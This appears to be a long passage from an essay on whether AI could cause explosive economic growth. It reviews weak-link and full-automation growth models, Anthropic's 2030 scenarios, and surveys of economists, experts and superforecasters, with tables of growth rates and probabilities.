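### Regulation, physical inputs and the pace of automation

Erdil and Besiroglu name three possible drivers of explosive growth. AI research could restore the old feedback between output and ideas, the number of AI workers could grow very fast, and rapid automation could cause a sudden burst of output. They discuss nine counterarguments, including regulation, shortages of physical inputs, slow automation, the difficulty of aligning AI with what people want, and a preference for goods made by people. They conclude that none of these rules out explosive growth, which they consider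 about as likely as not this century.

They take regulation seriously, but think it could stop explosive growth only if nearly all countries cooperated for a long time. Any country that stopped cooperating would gain a lot, and training AI gets cheaper every year. Suppose a country with 1 percent of world output allowed full automation and grew by 30 percent a year, while the rest of the world grew by 3 percent. After about twenty years it would produce as much as everyone else combined. Regulation in most countries would therefore delay a new growth mode by decades, but not prevent it.

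That calculation assumes that the country can get enough chips, energy and materials, which other countries could refuse to sell, and that some government will accept the upheaval. Benjamin Jones notes that most people live in countries that have failed to adopt even existing technology, where consumption is 5 to 20 times lower than in the richest countries, and sometimes 100 times lower. A strong incentive to grow has not been enough for them. But automation would fail worldwide only if every capable country chose not to automate, which seems unlikely over a hundred years.

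Physical inputs slow growth in these models rather than stop it. Land, energy and minerals receive less than 5 percent of income, and Trammell and Korinek see no clear rise in their share. If that share stayed at 5 percent while machines did all other work, long-run output growth would be 20 times TFP growth, up from one and a half times now. With TFP growth of 1.25 percent a year, output growth would approach 25 percent a year, but slowly. In the example with human research, growth would reach about 12 percent after 50 years, instead of the 16 percent in the table.

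The 5 percent share may not hold in an economy thousands of times larger. Trammell and Korinek suggest that it has stayed low only because people kept finding ways to use resources more efficiently. If efficiency gains fell behind growth, resources would take a growing share of income and eventually limit output. Firms also can't open mines and build power stations as fast as they can copy software, so energy supply could hold back growth for years at a time even if energy resources are plentiful.

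The pace of automation matters because a partly automated economy gets much less than a proportional share of the benefit. In Latham-Proença's model, growth rises from 2 percent to 18 percent if machines take over all the work that people do now. It reaches 12.1 percent if they take over three quarters of that work, and only 7.7 percent if they take over half. He assumes that the change takes 15 years, with a few years for AI research and office work and about another decade for factories, power and logistics, but he says this estimate is tentative. Some tasks may be impossible to automate, which would lower growth further.

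Rapid automation could also produce a level effect, a one-time rise in output, large enough to look explosive. If world output rose tenfold over eight years at a steady rate, it would grow 33 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as a year in which gross world product is more than 30 percent above its previous maximum, so each of the eight years would qualify. A forecast of explosive growth by their definition is therefore weaker than a forecast of a new growth mode.

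### How long the acceleration could last

Models in which growth accelerates towards infinity must eventually become inaccurate. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines how that might happen when AI systems improve their successors. He shows that growth can stay faster than exponential for ever without becoming infinite at any date. It becomes infinite only if the generation time, the time taken by one cycle of the feedback loop, shrinks rapidly towards zero. If every generation takes at least a month, for example, only a finite number fit into a decade. Ord expects a period of accelerating progress to end when the generation time can't get any shorter.

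Ord is writing about AI capability, but the reasoning also applies to factories. Suppose a robot factory takes two years to build and equip a copy of itself. Output then doubles every two years, or grows 41 percent a year. Better robots might shorten the two years for a while, but concrete would still have to set and chips would still have to go through hundreds of manufacturing steps. Growth would then probably level off at a high rate, as it would in a new growth mode. Erdil and Besiroglu find that even substantial delays between investment and results lower growth only slightly in their model. A delay of a few years would still rule out anything like Hanson's two-week doubling time.

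Energy use gives a rough idea of how long such a mode could last. According to Trammell and Korinek, people use less than one five-thousandth of the energy that reaches the Earth's surface as sunlight. If energy use grew as fast as output, it would equal all of that sunlight after about 12 doublings. That would take 175 years at 5 percent annual growth, 61 years at 15 percent and 32 years at 30 percent. Growth could last longer if the economy kept getting more output from each unit of energy, but it would have to slow earlier if only part of the sunlight could be captured.

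At 30 percent growth, output would double more times in 32 years than it did during either the hunting or the farming mode in Hanson's data. The number of doublings is a better measure here than the number of years, because a mode that multiplied output several thousandfold would change the world more than farming did, however short it was. If such a mode began in 2070, it could reach this energy limit by about 2102, so a forecast for 2126 might have to describe the economy that comes after it.

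## Growth models in which the tasks AI cannot do hold growth back

In full-automation models, the fastest growth comes only after machines do nearly all the work. Other models assume that some necessary work still needs people. Economists call such work a weak link if it improves slowly and so limits the output of the whole economy. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford present the most detailed of these models in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They conclude that AI could eventually make growth explode, but that weak links would make the acceleration slow.

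Charles Jones summarises the argument in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), published in the summer issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. His best-known example of a weak link is the rubber seal that turned brittle in the cold and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. According to the author note published with a Chinese translation, *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), Anthropic approached Jones about a job when the article was already in proof. He took leave from Stanford and began paid work at the company on 30 June 2026.

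### A job with one hundred tasks

Suppose that producing something takes 100 tasks, each lasting an hour. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, output is inversely proportional to the total hours. If AI makes 50 of the tasks instantaneous, the job still takes 50 hours, so output only doubles. If it makes 90 instantaneous, the job takes 10 hours and output rises tenfold. At 99, the job takes one hour and output rises a hundredfold. The limit on output disappears only when AI does all 100 tasks.

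Jones and Tonetti give the general formula

$$\text{new output} \div \text{old output} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

where *s* is the share of total costs that goes to the tasks AI makes free, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The result depends heavily on σ.

| Share of costs that becomes free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
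| 50 percent | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 90 percent | 1.8 times | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 99 percent | 3.2 times | 7.2 times | 100 times | 1 million times |

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. The published article seems to use 0.2, since Conversable Economist, a blog by the journal's managing editor, reports that replacing half of all inputs would raise GDP by 19 percent. Small sectors matter little except at the highest of these values. Software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2 percent if σ is 0.5.

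The formula leaves out the gains from moving people and machines into the remaining tasks. If AI made half of the tasks free and everybody moved to the other half with their equipment, output would double again, to four times the original. Jones and Tonetti calculate that infinitely productive AI in all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP, would raise output by only 18 percent. If the displaced workers all found jobs in the remaining tasks, the gain would still be only about 48 percent.

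The example also shows how hard it can be to tell a level effect from a new growth mode. Suppose that AI takes 30 years to make 90 percent of tasks free, with σ at 0.5. Output rises tenfold, which adds about 8 percentage points to annual growth over those 30 years. If people still have to do the last 10 percent of tasks, growth then returns to its earlier rate. To sustain the boom for another 30 years, AI would have to cut the remaining ten hours of work to one, and in the 30 years after that to six minutes. Each round of automation covers fewer tasks but adds just as much growth, so whether the boom becomes a new mode depends on the last few tasks.

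### Setting the parameters from past automation

In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms give each task to people or machines, whichever costs less. A firm automates a task when the cost of the machine falls to the cost of the worker, so at that moment it saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving quickly and people do not. This gives a simple account of TFP growth:

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people).

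The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and every other source of growth except better machines. In American private business from 1950 to 2023, productivity grew by −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2 percent a year. Nearly all of that growth therefore came from machines, which improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87 percent of that growth. Better machines for the tasks already automated would soon have made little difference, because the other tasks would have limited output.

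These figures depend on how many tasks machines had taken over in each decade, which no official statistics record. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks and judge when machines took them over. By its estimate, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Each year they took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did.

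Jones and Tonetti call this a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation were half as high, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improved would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The elasticity has better support. A review of many studies puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3, and the elasticity between tasks should be no higher than that. The falling share of income paid to computers also suggests that the elasticity between tasks is below 1.

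### Simulated growth over the next century

In Jones and Tonetti's growth simulations, better machines produce more ideas, which lead to still better machines and more automation. In one simulation, machines keep improving at the rate they have across private business. In the other, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry. The table shows growth in income per person from the March 2026 version of the paper.

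| | Past pattern continues | All machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines improve faster than people by | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2.0 percent | 4.2 percent |
| Growth in 2030 | just over 2 percent | above 6 percent |
| Growth in 2040 | below 2.5 percent | nearly 10 percent |
| Later | 2.5 percent in 2075 | infinite income before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

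If the past pattern continues, average income in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than it would be with steady 2 percent growth. In the main variant of this simulation, a new growth mode takes more than a century to arrive, with growth eventually approaching 19 percent a year. That figure depends on population growing by 1 percent a year. With a constant population, the same formula gives no long-run growth.

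Jones and Tonetti also vary what happens to the last tasks. Machines may eventually do everything, 3 percent of tasks may always need people, or the human share may shrink towards zero without reaching it. Growth explodes in the first case. If some tasks always need people, growth falls towards 0.5 percent, the assumed rate at which people get better at their work. If the past pattern continues, however, the three paths are practically identical for 75 years, so we could not use growth statistics up to about 2100 to work out which path the economy was on.

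The faster simulation starts at about twice the actual American growth rate, so its dates are too early. The numbers are also still changing. In slides from May 2026, Jones shows growth reaching 13 percent in this scenario. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) says growth reaches that rate in 2040 and that the newer version of the paper uses an elasticity of 0.2.

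Jones and Tonetti regard the two simulations as extremes and expect something in between. A date halfway between them would mean little, because one reaches infinity before 2060 and growth in the other barely speeds up by 2100. Weak links are therefore a strong argument against explosive growth in the next decade or two. Over a century, the outcome depends on whether machines for building and nursing start to improve as computers have, and we can't tell that from past automation.

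### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

Jones also co-wrote, with Korinek and others, the scenario model that Anthropic's research institute published in September 2026. The model divides American workers into cognitive occupations, which employ 62 percent of them, and all others. AI affects only the cognitive group. The model also assumes no progress in robotics, which is the main reason it stops at 2030. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Without AI, the economy grows by 2 percent a year.

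| By 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all human work that AI can affect | 20 percent | 30 percent | 50 percent |
| How much of that work uses AI | 20 percent | 40 percent | 60 percent |
| Share of all human work done with AI | 4 percent | 12 percent | 30 percent |
| Productivity gain where people use it | 35 percent | 57 percent | 120 percent |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50 percent | 75 percent | 90 percent |
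| GDP compared with no AI | 1.6 percent higher | 8.3 percent higher | 32 percent higher |
| GDP growth over the last year | 2.4 percent | 5.4 percent | 15.4 percent |
| Unemployment | 3.9 percent | 4.6 percent | 11.9 percent |

The scenarios are not forecasts, and Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to them. Only the extreme scenario reaches 15 percent growth, and it does so because its assumptions multiply. Each of the first three inputs (how much work AI can affect, how widely people use it and how much it helps) is at most about three times as large as in the modest scenario, but together they make AI's direct effect on productivity some 20 times as large. Nearly half of the extra output comes in the final year.

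Investment contributes even more than productivity does. As machines replace workers, the economy can use many more machines. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock ends up 56 percent larger than without AI, but this requires investors to respond quickly. According to the website The State of AI, halving the assumed response lowers the GDP gain from 32 to 21 percent and leaves average wages 9 percent lower than they would be without AI.

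Growth of 15 percent in one year would not show that a new growth mode had begun. Even a boom that transformed the country could be a level effect, a one-time rise in output without lasting faster growth. If AI made all cognitive work free, people would still have to do the other jobs. With the model's elasticity, output would rise by 60 percent if nothing else changed, or about sevenfold if every displaced worker found another job and investment kept pace. At the speed of the extreme scenario's final year, AI would produce the larger increase in about 15 years. Growth would then slow unless robots could take over the remaining work.

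### Five conditions for double-digit growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept that AI's abilities are exploding but doubt that economic growth will follow. They consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. They are arguing against people such as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has suggested that AI could push growth to 10 or 15 percent. Moll has also bet money that growth will stay below 15 percent.

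They recommend thinking about how rich we will be before thinking about growth rates. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 percent a year, and one that grows tenfold in that time grows by 16.6 percent. They suspect that most people would predict much slower growth if they started from future income levels. They are probably right, although people in 1800 would have found today's incomes just as hard to imagine.

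Moll and Imas admit that a textbook growth model can produce an explosion, but they think this happens only if five assumptions all hold. They decline to say what the economy might look like in 2080 or 2100, so the judgements in the table apply their list of assumptions to a question they left open.

| Assumption | Over fifteen years | Over a century |
|---|---|---|
| Automation is fast and covers the whole economy | likely to fail | fails only if important tasks always need people |
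| People keep spending heavily on what machines produce | may fail | may fail permanently |
| Somebody buys the output, and firms invest to produce it | may fail for years at a time | unlikely to fail throughout |
| AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much value | may fail in bad years | fails only if damage is repeated or catastrophic |
| AI automates research and makes technology grow explosively | uncertain | uncertain |

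The assumption that automation will be fast looks weakest in the short run, because machines would have to take over construction, care work and transport as well as office work. Over a century, slow adoption would only delay a new growth mode.

Weak demand is also mainly a short-run problem. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out that Anthropic's model calculates GDP from what the economy can produce, without accounting for whether anyone can afford to buy it. If many workers lost their incomes at once, spending could collapse and firms would have little reason to expand. But the income would still go to somebody, who over decades could spend it, invest it or pay taxes that support everyone else. A shortage of buyers could last a century only if governments repeatedly failed to correct it.

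Cyberattacks could be worse than their place on the list suggests. In the working-paper version of his article, Jones observes that weak links delay AI's benefits but may bring its dangers sooner, because an attacker can do great harm by breaking a single link. An attack on the financial system might set growth back a few years. Attacks could prevent a new growth mode for a century only if they kept recurring or permanently damaged the economy.

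Double-digit growth may not require explosive progress in research. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, GDP grows by 15.4 percent while the stock of ideas grows by only 2.0 percent a year, compared with 1.7 percent without AI. The growth comes from AI doing existing work more cheaply and from the investment that follows. Korinek and colleagues assume the gains from AI instead of deriving them, so their inputs already include any progress from AI improving itself. Still, a short burst of double-digit growth does not require all five of Moll and Imas's assumptions. To become a lasting growth mode, the burst would probably need automated research or machines that could take over production completely.

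The assumption about spending is different because time does not obviously help. It covers everything people want but machines can't fully produce, including messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and what Moll and Imas call relational goods, which people value partly because another person provides them.

### Removing the weak links

The most direct reply to Jones and Tonetti is that AI will soon remove the weak links. They name several tasks that people seem likely to do for at least several decades: looking after a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. The blog Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks the economy needs in order to grow, and growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. It argues that once robots can do general labour,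 it no longer matters how badly human work holds back output, because human work is no longer the weak link.

The logic is sound and agrees with Jones and Tonetti's own full-automation case, but Bayesian Investor disagrees with them about dates, arguing that AI became general-purpose only about a decade ago and that their data, which end between 2017 and 2023, are too old to show the effect. This is a fair criticism of any projection based on the past pattern. But the 2030 date assumes that rapid progress on computer-based tasks will extend to physical work, and progress on software is weak evidence of how fast factories can build millions of reliable robots. Bayesian Investor also expects energy and other physical limits to replace human labour as the main constraint after 2030.

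*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) likewise attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links. Jones is closer to the optimists than this explanation suggests. He writes that growth could eventually exceed 5 percent a year if AI automates almost all the weak links, and that in some models it exceeds 10 percent. He expects the largest gains to take decades because they come only when automation is nearly complete.

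Another reply is that people can avoid a slow task instead of waiting until machines can do it. If electricians stay expensive, putting up a new factory-built house may become cheaper than rewiring an old one. Jones and Tonetti's model has a fixed list of tasks, but people can invent new ways of doing each one, as farmers have tilled the soil by hand, with an ox and with a satellite-guided tractor. The model is less suited to new methods that make an old task unnecessary, and over a century there would be many of these. The true elasticity over long periods could therefore be higher than the estimates suggest. In the table above, the gain from 90 percent automation is less than threefold at an elasticity of 0.3 and a thousandfold at 0.75.

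### Cost disease and human-made services

If people don't move their spending away from the slow tasks, growth slows through an effect called Baumol's cost disease. A nurse may look after no more patients than nurses did fifty years ago, but hospitals have to raise nurses' pay as wages rise elsewhere, or the nurses will leave. Care therefore becomes more expensive compared with manufactured goods. If people still want nearly as much care, it takes a growing share of spending, and slow progress in care slows the whole economy's growth more and more.

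Suppose 10 percent of spending goes to services that never become more productive, while productivity everywhere else rises by 10 percent a year. The elasticity is again 0.5, and workers can move freely between the two sectors.

| Years from the start | Share of spending on the slow services | Growth of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 percent | 9 percent |
| 44 | 50 percent | 5 percent |
| 88 | 90 percent | 1 percent |

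By year 88 output has risen about 80-fold, and it can never exceed 100 times its starting level. With an elasticity of 1, the share would stay at 10 percent and growth at 9 percent forever. The cost disease occurs only if people keep buying the slow services as they become more expensive.

Demand for services performed by humans could hold growth back permanently, because the limit comes from what people want and not from what machines can do. A robot might play the violin or hear a confession perfectly and still not satisfy someone who wants a person to do it. The evidence on whether people would pay ever more for such services is mixed. Nordhaus found that since 1929 American consumers had shifted their spending slightly towards goods whose prices fell more slowly. But most of the music people hear today is recorded, although live performance never disappeared.

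A human task that production needs also differs from a human service that people enjoy. If factories can't run without human electricians, a shortage of electricians limits how many factories the economy can build, whereas a preference for human waiters doesn't slow the rate at which machines can build more machines. Bayesian Investor similarly argues that sport and care for dementia patients may stay human without limiting industrial expansion. Investment also counts towards GDP, so output could grow rapidly for a long time while households spent most of their money on services provided by other people. But owners would eventually have less reason to keep investing in factories if consumers wanted few of the extra goods.

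A lasting preference for services provided by people could therefore bring growth back to an ordinary rate, but usually after a very large boom. If such services started at 30 percent of spending in the same example, growth would begin at 7 percent and take about 34 years to fall to 3 percent, by which time output would be more than five times as large. For growth to be 3 percent from the start, these services would already have to make up 70 percent of spending.

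## Estimates of the probability from researchers, surveys and interest rates

The growth models allow almost any outcome over a century, so estimating a probability requires judging which assumptions will hold. Researchers and forecasting panels have published such judgements, and bond prices indirectly reflect what investors expect. Published figures for very fast growth this century range from below 3 percent to about 80 percent. Some of that spread is real disagreement, but much of it arises because the figures use different thresholds, deadlines and conditions.

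### Clancy and Besiroglu's debate

In *The Great Inflection?* (2023), Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu debate what would happen to growth if AI could do most or all of the work people do now. Clancy is an economist who studies innovation, and Besiroglu wrote the review of explosive-growth arguments with Ege Erdil. They define explosive growth as growth at least ten times as fast as in the past century, lasting at least a decade, which for income per person means about 20 percent a year. Besiroglu puts the chance of explosive growth at 65 percent. Clancy puts it at 10 to 20 percent and expects growth near the bottom of the explosive range if it happens.

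Clancy explains his doubts with an example. In his example, inventing new technology takes many tasks, and each task needs 1 percent more hours every year because ideas get harder to find. If machines take over 1 percent of the tasks each year, the displaced workers can supply those extra hours, so growth stays at 2 percent however long automation continues. Growth explodes only if automation becomes much faster or covers every task.

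Clancy expects neither soon, because of what he calls "a billion little bottlenecks". Crops take a season to grow, new drugs need clinical trials, and many professions require a licence. Many jobs have no written instructions, so a robot might have to learn them as slowly as an apprentice does. Clancy accepts that no single obstacle would prevent explosive growth, and his argument relies on there being so many. If an industry escaped all the obstacles, its products would become cheap and it would shrink as a share of GDP.

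Besiroglu replies that partial automation is enough if it happens quickly. He estimates that with three quarters of all tasks automated, a tenfold increase in digital workers would raise output as much as doubling every human input, and that chip factories could supply that many digital workers. He expects AI to go from doing a fifth of tasks to doing nine tenths within a few decades. Slow experiments could run in parallel, with engineers launching dozens of rocket designs at once instead of one a year.

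Clancy's best evidence is that firms have had growing reasons to automate for a century, and have automated, without economic growth accelerating. Besiroglu answers that each earlier machine replaced a small part of production and forced firms to reorganise around it, while AI could take over many tasks with few changes. This is more plausible for software than for hospitals and building sites.

Despite their different estimates, both accept that complete automation would make growth self-reinforcing. Clancy's estimate is low mainly because he thinks the economy will be slow to adopt AI, even for work it could do. His argument would imply a much higher probability if machines took over nearly all work within twenty years.

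### From a conditional to an overall probability

Both figures assume that the AI exists. The overall chance of explosive growth is

chance that such AI arrives × chance of explosive growth if it does.

This calculation ignores explosive growth from any other cause, which seems safe. Besiroglu gives about an 80 percent chance of arrival this century and a 65 percent chance of explosive growth if that happens. Multiplying the two gives a 52 percent chance of explosive growth this century and a 48 percent chance of none. Clancy gives no figure for arrival. If we assume the same 80 percent, his estimates imply an 84 to 92 percent chance of no explosive growth, with a midpoint of 88 percent. The table shows the chance of no explosive growth for other values.

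| Chance that the AI arrives | Clancy, 10 percent if it does | Clancy, 20 percent if it does | Besiroglu, 65 percent if it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 95 percent | 90 percent | 68 percent |
| 80 percent | 92 percent | 84 percent | 48 percent |
| 95 percent | 91 percent | 81 percent | 38 percent |

Erdil and Besiroglu give a similar overall probability, with roughly even odds for this century. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, describe those odds as conditional on the AI arriving, which would make the overall chance only 40 percent. But Erdil and Besiroglu's wording covers both the automation and the growth that follows.

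Published estimates of an 80 percent chance of advanced AI by 2100 are common, but they define advanced AI differently. Besiroglu means AI that matches people in both range and ability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also reports a median of 80 percent, but only for non-physical work. The AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The forecasters estimated the chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If it arrives, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance that it comes before 2039 and a 25 percent chance that it comes after 2065.

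Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy cites a third 80 percent figure, from Ajeya Cotra, who estimated a 50 percent chance by 2050 and an 80 percent chance by 2100 of AI that drives world growth to 20 or 30 percent a year. Her model estimates when the computing power to train such an AI would become affordable, not what the AI would do to the economy. Her figure therefore belongs with the estimates of when AI will arrive, and it does not imply only a 20 percent chance of a century without explosive growth.

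Estimates for all work, including physical work, are lower and depend heavily on the question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports two medians from a large survey of AI researchers, 2047 for AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The review attributes the gap to the time needed to deploy AI. But the second question was only about whether machines could do every occupation, so some of the gap must come from the wording. The survey is from 2023, and the second median was 2164 a year earlier.

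The chance that the AI arrives by 2100 could therefore reasonably be anything from a little under 50 percent to well over 80 percent, depending on how much physical work it has to do. Which figure is used changes Besiroglu's result a lot and Clancy's very little. Extending the deadline to 2126 matters less. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, 80 percent by 2100 becomes about 88 percent by 2126. The chance of no explosive growth then falls from 48 to 42 percent using Besiroglu's figure, and from 88 to 87 percent using Clancy's midpoint.

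All these results somewhat overstate the chance that AI will not start a new growth mode. Lasting growth of 10 percent a year would fail Besiroglu's test, even though it is three times the world economy's current rate. Clancy himself thinks it very likely that advanced AI would speed up growth.

### Long-range questions put to forecasters

Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on short-range questions about world events, give far lower odds. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had 80 of them and 89 experts spend four months on questions about catastrophic risks. One question was whether world GDP would exceed its previous peak by more than 15 percent in any year by 2100. Rose Hadshar reports a median probability of 2.75 percent for superforecasters and 19 percent for experts. Only a few dozen people answered this question, and they made their final forecasts a month before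 OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The superforecasters' median forecast was a 75 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare by 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Dividing their 2.75 percent chance of 15 percent growth by that 75 percent suggests that they saw less than a 4 percent chance of such growth even if such AI arrived. That is well below Clancy's figure, even though their question was much easier to satisfy, requiring only one year of 15 percent growth. The estimate is rough because different people answered the two questions and medians do not combine exactly.

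A follow-up survey gives a reason to distrust the experts' number. Experts gave transformative AI, defined as the same 15 percent growth, a 16 percent chance by 2070, but gave that growth only a 10 percent chance by 2100. An event can't be less likely when it has thirty more years to happen. The AI specialists among them were even less consistent, giving 15 percent for transformative AI and 5 percent for the growth, while the superforecasters gave 3.8 and 3 percent. It seems that the phrase "transformative AI" made experts think of the technology, and that the question about GDP alone made them think of past growth.

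Users of the forecasting site Metaculus are far more bullish. In *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow*, Barnett asked them whether growth would reach at least 30 percent in any of the fifteen years after human-level AI. The median probability among the 165 people who answered was 57 percent. People who choose to answer such a question are probably more interested in AI than most, just as superforecasters are used to questions on which little changes. Neither group has a track record of forecasting growth over several decades.

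| Who | Growth | Deadline | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Besiroglu | ten times the past rate for a decade | not stated | AI can do most or all work | 65 percent |
| Clancy | ten times the past rate for a decade | not stated | AI can do most or all work | 10–20 percent |
| Davidson | above 30 percent | 2100 | sufficiently advanced AI | 30 percent |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | above 30 percent in one year | 2100 | none | about 50 percent |
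| Metaculus users | 30 percent in one year | 15 years after the AI | human-level AI | 57 percent |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | above 15 percent in one year | 2100 | none | 2.75 percent |
| Experts, 2022 | above 15 percent in one year | 2100 | none | 19 percent |

### Forecasts of growth for 2030 and 2050

The most detailed study of the question is by Karger and colleagues, in a joint project of the Forecasting Research Institute and economists at several universities and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they collected forecasts for the American economy from 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents spent eight hours on the survey on average. The study invited almost 4,900 experts, so the few who accepted may not be typical. Only two came from the list of Nobel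 laureates and other prominent economists.

Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030, at the cost and reliability of a person:

- In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant. It does half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- In the moderate scenario AI handles nearly all five-day programming jobs, runs laboratories that make rapid advances in solar cells, and drives taxis anywhere a person could.
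- In the rapid scenario AI surpasses people in most cognitive and physical tasks. It finishes years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory in the world.

Economists gave these scenarios average probabilities of 39, 47 and 14 percent. Their median forecasts for annual growth from 2025 to 2029 were 2.0 percent in the slow scenario, 2.6 in the moderate one and 3.3 in the rapid one. The next table compares each group's overall forecast with its forecast for the rapid scenario.

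| Median annual US growth | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid AI | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 percent | 3.3 percent | 2.5 percent | 3.5 percent |
| AI experts | 2.5 percent | 3.7 percent | 3.0 percent | 5.3 percent |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 percent | 3.7 percent | 2.5 percent | 4.0 percent |
| General public | 2.4 percent | 3.5 percent | 2.8 percent | 4.5 percent |

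The last column is the most relevant to a new growth mode. Even if machines surpass people at most work by 2030, the median economist expects growth twenty years later to be 3.5 percent, a rate the United States last sustained for a decade in the 1990s. The median economist also sees a one-in-ten chance of growth above 7 percent and the same chance of growth below 1 percent. Total factor productivity would grow by 2.5 percent a year, which is about twice its normal rate but less than the threefold increase in Brynjolfsson's definition of transformative AI.

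The economists' overall growth forecast is modest but higher than most others. Official projections for the late 2040s are 1.3 and 1.6 percent. According to Karger and colleagues, economists' models of AI's effect differ even more. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, projects that AI will make American output 3.7 percent higher by 2075, while the OECD expects AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth for a decade. Such models usually start from a list of tasks that existing AI can help with, so they are a poor guide to 2075.

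In their written explanations, the economists' most common reason for expecting so little growth from such capable AI was that new technologies spread slowly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. Others pointed to trade wars, climate change, an ageing population and falling immigration, or to the years it takes to build power stations and data centres. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same title, several said that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth. Some thought that war, unrest or a large exit from the workforce could reduce GDP. The respondents with the highest forecasts mostly expected AI to produce scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh these obstacles.

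Slow adoption explains the forecasts for 2030 much better than those for 2050, because by 2050 the machines that existed in 2030 should be having close to their strongest effect. Karger and colleagues also suspect that respondents anchored on past growth figures, which the survey displayed prominently.

A newer survey of experts, conducted in June and July 2026, gave somewhat higher numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that, if AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5 percent in 2050 and gives a one-in-ten chance of at least 10 percent growth. For developing economies, the median forecast is about 6 percent, barely above their growth rate in the 2000s. Some respondents argued that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries.

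Forecasters who predict these modest growth rates still think AI could be very important. In the spring of 2026 the same panel rated the likely impact of AI by 2040 on a scale by the statistician Nate Silver. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave a 24 percent chance that AI would rank with agriculture and a further 11 percent that it would rank with the rise of humans. Together, that is a 35 percent chance of AI that meets Karnofsky's short definition of transformative AI by 2040. Perhaps the experts think AI could change the world that much without raising growth far. Or they may approach questions about importance and GDP in different frames of mind, as the experts of 2022 apparently did.

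These growth forecasts are good evidence that most economists expect no new growth mode by 2050. None of them extends past that year, so they are weak evidence about the following 75 years.

### Disagreement about AI and disagreement about economics

The economist Tom Cunningham, who collected published forecasts of AI's effect on growth, concluded in 2025 that people disagree mainly about how capable AI will become. Given the same AI, he argued, they would largely agree on the economics. Karger and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. They divide the total variation in the economists' forecasts for 2045–49 into four parts:

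- 75 percent is each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a given AI scenario.
- 19 percent is disagreement between economists about growth within a given scenario.
- 5 percent is each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen.
- 0.3 percent is disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen.

Economists disagree far more about what AI would do to the economy than about how capable it will become. The middle half of economists put the chance of rapid AI progress between 7 and 20 percent. Economists forecast that growth to 2030 would be only 1.3 percentage points higher in the rapid scenario than in the slow one, so this 13-point gap changes the growth forecast by less than 0.2 points. Among forecasts that assume rapid progress, the middle half runs from 2.9 to 4.5 percent, a range of 1.6 points.

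The probability that AI arrives matters more under Besiroglu's view of the economics than under Clancy's. Raising it from 50 to 95 percent adds 29 percentage points to Besiroglu's estimate of the chance of explosive growth, but only about 7 points at Clancy's midpoint. Cunningham could therefore be right about people who expect advanced AI to transform growth, even though Karger and colleagues are right about academic economists.

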